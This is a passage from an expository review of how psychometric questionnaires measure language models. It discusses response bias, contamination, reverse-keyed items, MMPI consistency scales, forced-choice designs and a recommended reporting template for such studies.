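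Response bias makes the raw answers to opposite-keyed items correlate positively. Similar wording, at least as these embeddings measure it, would leave them uncorrelated, so it can't explain the positive correlations that Meyer and colleagues found. But it could make a scale look reliable after the bias has been removed.

People's answers sometimes show structure that isn't in the wording of the items. In a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms that Yanitski and Westbury cite, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the text, probably because these symptoms occur together in the same people even though people describe them differently. A similar pattern in models' answers would be good evidence that something other than wording connects the items, unless the models had learned the pattern from texts about people.

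### Recognising the questionnaire

The best-known questionnaires are widely available online, often with their scoring keys, so models have probably been trained on them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for knowledge of four of these questionnaires, which cover the Big Five, values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

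| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait |
| Fill in a missing key word | 39% | 79% | None |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on the Big Five |
| Give the score for each answer option (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 to 1.94 for guessing |
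| Choose the answer that gives a requested score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17 for guessing |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false matches. The scoring task included reverse-keyed items, so GPT-5's error of 0.01 means that it identified almost perfectly which way each item counts. Llama 3.1 405B had an error of 2.29, which is worse than guessing.

Han and colleagues interpret these results as strong contamination, but the results reflect both memorised wording and the ability to infer the trait from an item's meaning. The average model's versions of the items were no closer to the originals than a plain definition of the trait would be, so it had not memorised much of the text. It could still name the trait because the items make it obvious. Anyone can tell that "is talkative" concerns extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. But GPT-5 had clearly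 memorised much of the wording.

Either kind of knowledge could undermine reverse-keyed items as a safeguard. A model that knows what an item measures and in which direction it counts can present itself as calm by rejecting "I worry about things" and accepting "I keep my cool". A balanced key doesn't reveal this, just as it doesn't reveal social desirability, and alpha is high if models differ in how calm they present themselves to be.

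Han and colleagues told the models which score to reach, so their result doesn't show that models do this by default. In Meyer and colleagues' panel, the positive forward-reverse correlations show that differences between models mostly did not come from consistent self-presentation. But the panel included few of the most capable models, which may make more use of what they know.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested whether models answer more consistently when it is obvious what an item measures. The researchers rewrote 84 items on values and personality to hide what they measure, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". For each of eight open models, they then calculated eta-squared, the share of the variation in the model's item scores that depends on which trait or value each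 item measures. Eta-squared is high if, say, a model scores high on every agreeableness item and low on every neuroticism item.

For the Big Five, average eta-squared fell from 0.49 to 0.24, with a drop in all eight models. Chance alone would give about 0.09. For values, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, but this drop was not statistically significant and appeared in only five models. Recognition of the items seems to explain part of the consistency on the personality items. But the new items are also more specific, and many talkative people do stop when others have run out of things to say. Human answers to the same rewritten items would show how much of the drop comes from this added specificity.

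Post-training may strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, average eta-squared rose from 0.42 to 0.61 after tuning for the original value items but stayed at 0.45 for the rewritten items. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs, but with only four pairs, a one-sided p-value can't be below 0.0625, and the personality items showed no consistent pattern.

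Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) note in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss a model's performance as memorisation often don't show how much it relied on memory, or explain why relying on memory would disqualify it. People also rely on memory in tasks that seem to require reasoning. Similarly, a person answering a questionnaire knows what "is talkative" is about and may have a favourite self-description ready. Recognising an item matters only if it produces consistent answers that nothing else about the respondent supports.

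### From questionnaires to ordinary replies

The same study looked for such support by comparing the models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they gave to ordinary replies. It used 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns or online forums, each with five ready-made replies. Human ratings had already linked many of these replies to values or traits. If a model's consistent answers about agreeableness reflect a lasting disposition, the model should also tend to give agreeable replies a higher probability across different questions.

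On the questionnaires, eta-squared was far above chance for both values and the Big Five, but for the replies it was indistinguishable from chance for both. The replies' average eta-squared for values was 0.04, which is what assigning replies to values at random would give. A model's trait rankings on two versions of the BFI correlated at 0.77 on average, but its rankings on the longer version and on the replies correlated at only 0.26.

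The drop from about 0.5 to 0.04 exaggerates the difference between models and people, because the replies are weak indicators of values even for humans. When the researchers scored the same replies by how much people identified with them, eta-squared was 0.084, compared with 0.023 expected by chance. Still, people showed a small but clear structure on this material, while models showed none.

The scoring may have hidden some structure in the models. Each reply's score was the total log-probability of its tokens, which falls with every additional token, so a long reply gets a low score whatever values it expresses. The gap in rankings remained when the researchers used the average per token instead. The method also covers only fixed replies, and a model's dispositions might be clearer in text it generates.

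Eta-squared describes the pattern of scores within one model, while alpha depends on differences between respondents. A high eta-squared can simply mean that a model gives flattering answers about every trait. But researchers conclude from both statistics that consistent answers reveal a stable disposition, and this experiment is direct evidence against that conclusion for eight models.

### If the scores predict behaviour

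A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour may not care why answers vary together. An employer, for example, can use any score that predicts which applicants will be punctual. By this standard, a questionnaire for models would be useful if its scores predicted how the models treat users, even if the answers came entirely from memorised text.

Psychologists disagree about whether that would make the questionnaire valid. Cronbach and Meehl judged a measure by its relations to other measures and to behaviour. In 2004, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected this view and argued that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the test results. The first view is enough for anyone who only needs predictions.

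Evidence that questionnaire scores predict models' behaviour is mixed. Serapio-García and colleagues found that persona prompts change both questionnaire scores and written text, but default scores have mostly failed to predict behaviour. Jung and colleagues compared 13 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with reference letters, housing recommendations and personal advice that the models wrote. They left out alpha because it requires a proper sample of individuals, and nobody knows what that would be for language models. Instead, they checked whether answers stayed the same when the test changed slightly. After rewording, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 people. Consistency fell sharply when the answer options appeared in reverse order, with Qwen 2.5 7B giving the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism test.

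The rewording result counts in favour of the questionnaires, since a model that only reproduced memorised items should do worse on new versions. But the models' scores on the same tests did not match what they wrote. Stable answers to reworded items may show that a model understands a statement and responds to it consistently, without showing how it will behave elsewhere.

The choice of judge also matters. Contreras had both people and three language models rate the replies to ordinary prompts. On responsiveness, a broad scale about being a good assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but not after correcting for testing several scales. A researcher who relied on the automated judges would have concluded that the scale works. The correlations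 may differ because similar training gave the judges and the models they rated similar ideas about what a good assistant is like.

The fourth premise shouldn't require an account of how the model produces its answers, because evidence that scores predict behaviour could in principle replace one. A high alpha wouldn't provide that evidence. Researchers would need to show that scores predict behaviour in models and situations they hadn't used to develop the test, and a correlation they can't explain may disappear the next time training changes.

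### Tests made for models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI systems and develop new tests instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot is dead.

Psychologists calibrated psychological questionnaires on a particular human population, so the relation between items and traits may be different in models. The traits themselves may also not apply to models, since they summarise the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. Meyer and colleagues give the example of the item "I like to go to parties". A model can choose an answer, but it is unclear what would make the answer true.

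Measurement invariance is the formal version of the first problem. A test is invariant if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. For a single item, Sühr and colleagues use the equation

answer = a + λT + e

where T is the trait level, λ is the item's loading, a is a constant and e is noise. Invariance in the strict sense requires all parts of this relation to be the same for people and models.

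Response bias violates the assumption that answers vary only with the trait T and noise. A model that leans towards agreement gives higher answers than an unbiased person with the same trait level. If every model had the same lean, only the constant a would differ from the human value, so comparisons between models would remain fair but comparisons with people would not. In reality the lean varies between models, so it acts as a second common cause of their answers, alongside T.

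Sühr and colleagues also criticise tests that a claim about a model's traits can hardly fail. Average human scores on the BFI-2 range from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait, and a model that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 3 on a balanced scale. Average scores that resemble human ones are therefore almost no evidence that a model has a human-like personality.

Some evaluations don't need to meet these requirements. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models on shared tasks. A ranking can be useful without measuring "intelligence" or any other trait, so their objection is to interpreting the scores as measures of such traits.

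Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs Aren't Human* by a different method, a review of earlier research. They list six features of human personality traits: traits are internal, stable over time, consistent across situations, different between individuals, relevant to behaviour, and useful for summarising it. They find that models fully meet none of them. Some of this evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. For example, they treat the fact that models change their answers when told to adopt a personality as evidence against consistency, but an actor who plays a villain can still have a consistent personality. They leave open the possibility that models have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions or how much they adapt to the person they are talking to.

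Hussain and colleagues warn against settling that question too early by claiming that a model can't have some capacity because it is "just" a next-token predictor or "just" a machine. A simple training objective doesn't guarantee a simple system, they argue, since evolution also selected for little more than reproduction. They ask critics to apply the same standards to people and models and to rely on observable behaviour. Their paper is about cognition in general and doesn't argue that models have it, so it doesn't support any particular questionnaire score. But by their standard, failing to find the same pattern in a model's ordinary replies is a reason to reject its alpha, while the fact that it produces answers token by token is not.

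New items alone don't make alpha easier to interpret. The statements Contreras wrote for AI systems can't be familiar to models from decades of psychology papers, but they too produced high alphas and revealed little about behaviour. It is still obvious what such statements measure, so a model can answer them to fit a general picture of a good assistant.

Sühr and colleagues name further problems that better wording can't solve. Calibrating a test requires a population, and researchers haven't agreed whether one model is an individual or a population of possible personas. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few base models. Developers may also replace most of the models in a calibration sample before the results are published, whereas human norms can stay useful for years.

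## Checks and test designs that expose response bias

Response bias can distort tests written for language models as easily as tests borrowed from psychology. To detect it, researchers need questions on which the trait and the bias lead to different answers. Reverse-keyed items serve this purpose when the bias is a tendency to agree. Detecting other biases requires changing the answer scale, the statistical model or the task itself.

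### Balanced keys and separate means

The easiest remedy is to use equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items and to publish the raw means F and R for each model, so that readers can work out the bias and trait estimates themselves. Each score that researchers interpret needs this balance, since a questionnaire that is balanced overall can still contain one-sided facets. The BFI-2 has equal numbers of both kinds of item for every trait and every facet, as Yoshino, Shimotsukasa and colleagues (2022) point out in *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*.

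Even with a balanced key, each item still contains the bias. Yoshino and colleagues therefore centred the answers of 487 students and 500 other adults before looking for the five traits. They subtracted each person's mean raw answer across all 60 items from each of that person's answers. On a balanced questionnaire this mean is about 3 + b whatever the person's traits, so the subtraction removes b. If all the items were forward-keyed, it would also remove much of the trait.

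Centring also shows that a balanced key can't create a trait. Suppose models differ only in bias, bias and noise each have a variance of 1, and the questionnaire has 60 items, with 12 balanced items per trait. Alpha for one trait is −1.09 before centring and 0.02 afterwards, because centring removes the bias and the items have no other source of correlation. If half of the bias variance were trait variance instead, centring would raise alpha from 0.78 to 0.86.

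Balancing regular and reverse-keyed items still misses flattering self-descriptions. It also cancels acquiescence fully only if, as Konstabel and colleagues note, acquiescence works the same way on items with and without a negation.

### An acquiescence factor

Researchers can instead estimate the bias within a factor model. The random intercept method mentioned earlier does this by adding a factor that shifts all of a respondent's raw answers by the same amount.

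In *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without an acquiescence factor, using the answers of 2,522 people in Germany. Two of the scale's four items express control over one's life ("I'm my own boss") and two express the lack of it ("Fate often gets in the way of my plans"). A model with one trait fitted badly (CFI = 0.834). Treating the two pairs as separate traits raised the CFI to 0.995, and so did keeping one trait and adding an acquiescence factor. That factor accounted for about 11% to 16% of the variance in each item.

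Petrowski and colleagues chose the version with acquiescence because it needs only one trait, but the two versions estimate the same number of parameters and fit almost equally well, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Some people may agree with both kinds of item because they tend to agree, while others may hold the coherent view that hard work pays off and fate often interferes. Answers to unrelated questions would help distinguish these explanations, because a general tendency to agree should show up there too.

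The method assumes that the bias affects all items equally, that it is unrelated to the trait, and that the scale contains reverse-keyed items. The first assumption is doubtful when answers cluster at one end of the scale. A model that already answers 5 cannot agree more strongly, so its bias can't show on that item.

The method is better suited to estimating the bias in a panel of respondents than to correcting one model's score because, as described earlier, it failed both with the language models that Sühr and colleagues tested and with individual human scores.

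### Pairs of items that check each other

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) checks for inconsistent answers with pairs of true-false items. Its Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) uses pairs with similar or opposite content and counts the pairs that a respondent answers inconsistently. Its True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) uses only opposite pairs. TRIN adds a point when both answers are "true" and subtracts one when both are "false" (Pitta, 2016, *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form*).

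The difference matters because a respondent who always says "true" is consistent on every similar pair. The table shows average raw scores for a simplified test with 30 similar and 10 opposite pairs in VRIN and 20 opposite pairs in TRIN.

| Respondent | VRIN | TRIN |
|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent | 0 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 20 | 0 |
| Always "true" | 10 | +20 |
| Always "false" | 10 | −20 |
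| Treats opposite statements as if they meant the same, and accepts half of them | 10 | 0 |

VRIN alone gives the last three respondents the same score. TRIN separates the two with a response bias from the one that misreads reversals, because the latter's "true" pairs and "false" pairs cancel out. The real scales convert raw scores to T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference group. University of Minnesota Press's *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015) treats a T-score above 80 on either scale as a sign of an invalid record.

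Evidence from human testing supports using both TRIN and VRIN. Pitta describes a 1988 study in which Auke Tellegen tested earlier versions of the two scales in another questionnaire. TRIN identified 97% to 99% of the records with uniform agreement or disagreement. VRIN identified almost half of the random records but was ineffective at detecting the uniform ones. The MMPI-3 adds a combined index, CRIN, which is listed with the other two in Pearson's *MMPI-3 scales*.

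*MindShift*, which found the alphas around 0.8 mentioned earlier, used both scales on language models but relied more on VRIN. The models answered as personas, with a fresh context for each item. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, and the researchers excluded it because of its TRIN score. They then judged the remaining models by VRIN. Alphas were high for models with VRIN below 80, though they began to fall once VRIN passed 60. This is expected, since random answers raise VRIN and lower alpha. The pattern confirms that VRIN finds erratic models, but a model with low VRIN and high alpha could still lean clearly towards "true".

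Two other MMPI scales, L and K, give a rough idea of whether any did. They detect people who present themselves as unusually virtuous or well adjusted. According to University of Minnesota Press, all 15 L items and all but one of the 30 K items count towards the score when the answer is "false". A model that nearly always says "true" must score low on both, and Falcon-7B Instruct had T-scores of 38 and 36. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, playing the same 100 personas, scored 38 and 39. The two models' scores differ by no more than five points on any of the 18 scales that *MindShift* lists for both.

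Qwen2.5-72B's profile looks much like the excluded one, but this doesn't prove that it had a response bias, because frank answers about ordinary faults also lower L and K. The share of "true" answers and the TRIN score for every model would show whether it did.

T-scores also depend on the reference group. *MindShift* calculated its personality T-scores from the answers of 41 language models instead of people. If researchers did the same for TRIN, a tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of content would look average if most models shared it, and would go unnoticed. Raw counts avoid this problem.

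### Reversing the answer scale

Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the wording of the items and reversing the answer scale on half of them, so that 5 means strong disagreement on those items. This would take less work than writing reversed statements, but they did not test it. Whether it would work depends on what the model is biased toward.

Suppose a model has a trait level of 4, a lean of 0.3 towards agreement and 0.5 towards high numbers. Reversing the scale flips only the lean towards agreement.

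| Raw answer | 5 means strong agreement | 5 means strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed item | 3 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 4.8 | 3 − 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| Reverse-keyed item | 3 − 1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.8 | 3 + 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 4.2 |

With forward-keyed items only, a researcher would flip the 2.2 to 3.8 and average it with the 4.8 to get 4.3. This average no longer contains the preference for high numbers, but it still contains the lean towards agreement. Reversing half of the answer scales can therefore replace reverse-keyed items if models favour numbers or positions, but not if they favour agreement.

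Using both kinds of reversal separates all three influences. The four answers average 3.5, and the 0.5 above the midpoint is the preference for high numbers. The columns average 3.8 and 3.2, and half the difference, 0.3, is the lean towards agreement. Once the right-hand column is flipped, the forward-keyed answers average 4.3 and the reverse-keyed ones 2.3. Adding half of that difference to the midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 4.

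A model may also ignore the new labels and answer 4.8 and 2.8 in both columns. Its trait estimate would be a moderate-looking 3. The mistake is visible in the raw answers, because the forward-keyed answer stays above the reverse-keyed one when it should be lower. This is a real risk because the models that Jung and colleagues tested often changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order.

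If each request starts in a fresh context, researchers can ask a model every item in both layouts instead of splitting the items into two halves. This doubles the number of requests but removes any doubt about whether the halves contain comparable items.

### Choosing between statements

In a forced-choice test, the respondent picks the statement that describes them better, for example "A: I worry about things" or "B: I keep my cool". Neither option means "agree", so a tendency to agree can't affect the answer. But a preference for the letter A or the first position can, as in the choices between gambles described earlier. If the test always lists the anxious statement first, a model that favours A will score as anxious.

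Showing each pair of options in both orders exposes a model's preference for one position. If the model chooses the same letter in both orders on 20 of 50 pairs, only the other 30 contain information about which options it prefers. Randomising the order once per pair is a weaker check, because it turns the position preference into noise without showing how large that preference is.

Forced choice has a second cost when each pair contrasts two different traits. Every choice gives a point to one trait and withholds it from another, so all respondents have the same total. The total then has a variance of 0, and with five traits of equal variance V and average covariance C,

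0 = 5V + 20C, so C = −V/4.

The traits must therefore correlate at −0.25 on average, even if they are unrelated or rise together. A model that is high on every trait can also get the same scores as one that is low on all of them. Pairing the two poles of a single trait avoids this, but one pole is usually more flattering. Statements about different traits are easier to match for how flattering they are. Test makers must choose between comparing levels across models and limiting social desirability bias.

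Changing the format may itself alter the results. Kriegmair and Wulff cite evidence that models' personality scores shift substantially with the testing method, including Li and colleagues' (2025) comparison of forced choice with rating scales.

### Many controlled judgements

The word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff, described earlier, gives up self-description altogether. Its analysis treats each rating as a sum:

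rating = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

- μ is the average of all ratings.
- τ is what the models agree on about the word.
- β is the model's general lean towards high or low ratings.
- ι is the model's particular reaction to that word.
- ε is the variation between repeated ratings of the same word by the same model.

If a model rates every word one point higher than the other models do, the difference goes into β. If it consistently rates only "thunder" higher, the difference goes into ι. Repeated ratings, which the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, are necessary because a single rating can't show whether an unusual answer would recur.

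On average, agreement about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the particular reactions mentioned earlier accounted for 16.9%. General leans and variation between repetitions made up the remaining 51%. Separating these parts made the models easier to tell apart. A model's own reactions to words on thirteen qualities explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of its reactions on the fourteenth as other models' reactions did. With the unseparated ratings, a model's own ratings explained only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much as other models' ratings did.

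Task wording may have affected the size of the leans. Morality was the only quality that models rated on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and it stood out for its substantial lean. For pleasantness, the models rated how positive and how negative each word was, and the researchers subtracted the negative rating from the positive one. This cancels a preference for high numbers, much as a balanced key does, and the resulting scores mostly reflected agreement between models. Two qualities are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since models' views may differ more on morality than on pleasantness.

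The method has no equivalent of reverse-keyed items for most qualities, so β remains ambiguous. A model with high morality ratings may tend to agree, or it may treat more words as morally significant. ι avoids that ambiguity but can include the effect of another response style. A model that uses a wider range of the scale will rate high words higher and low words lower than other models do, and the equation counts these differences as particular reactions to those words. The comparison simulations didn't vary the models' ranges, so they don't rule this out. The effect is probably modest, since a standard deviation of 30% around the models' average range would add about 3 percentage points to ι, well short of 16.9.

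Another approach removes the answer scale. Meyer and colleagues cite work on political bias by Faulborn and colleagues (2025), in which models respond in their own words to many paraphrases of a proposition. The researchers classify the stance of each response and include sensitivity to the prompt in their statistical model. A preference for a number or letter can't directly affect these answers, but a habit of agreeing with the proposition in the prompt still could.

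### A minimum report

Most published studies of language models use ordinary questionnaires, and reporting a few extra figures would make their results much easier to judge. The table shows the figures a researcher could report for an imaginary study of neuroticism, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What to report | Imaginary result |
|---|---|
| Respondent unit | 40 models, each counted once, without personas; fresh context for each item; temperature zero |
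| Keying proportion | p = 0.5 (10 forward-keyed and 10 reverse-keyed items) |
| Raw means, averaged over models | F = 3.3, R = 3.5 |
| Standard deviation across models | 0.68 for both F and R |
| Forward-reverse correlation | +0.65 |
| Alpha, forward-keyed items only | 0.87 |
| Alpha, reverse-keyed items only | 0.87 |
| Alpha, all 20 items after recoding | 0.39 |
| Known-answer item, "A triangle has three sides" | 5 before recoding, 1 after |

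Each half of the scale looks reliable on its own, and a researcher who had used only one half could have published an alpha of 0.87. But models that agree more with the forward-keyed items also agree more with the reverse-keyed ones, and alpha drops to 0.39 when the key is balanced. The bias estimates average 0.4, and they vary more across models (standard deviation 0.62) than the trait estimates do (0.28). These results show a response bias that differs between models, but they are a poor basis for ranking the models on neuroticism.

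The triangle item checks whether the data file was recoded correctly. The researcher labels it as reverse-keyed so that it is recoded with the real items, but leaves it out of the score. Nearly every model should answer 5, which recoding turns into 1. Scale direction is easy to get wrong, even when the scale is carefully documented. Kriegmair and Wulff used an arousal scale that ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, while the published human ratings ran the other way, so they had to subtract each model rating from 10. On that scale, a word such as "panic" could serve as the known-answer item.

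In the imaginary study, forgetting to recode the reverse-keyed items would raise alpha for the 20 items from 0.39 to 0.91. The only obvious sign of the error would be that the scored file has a 5 for the triangle item instead of a 1.
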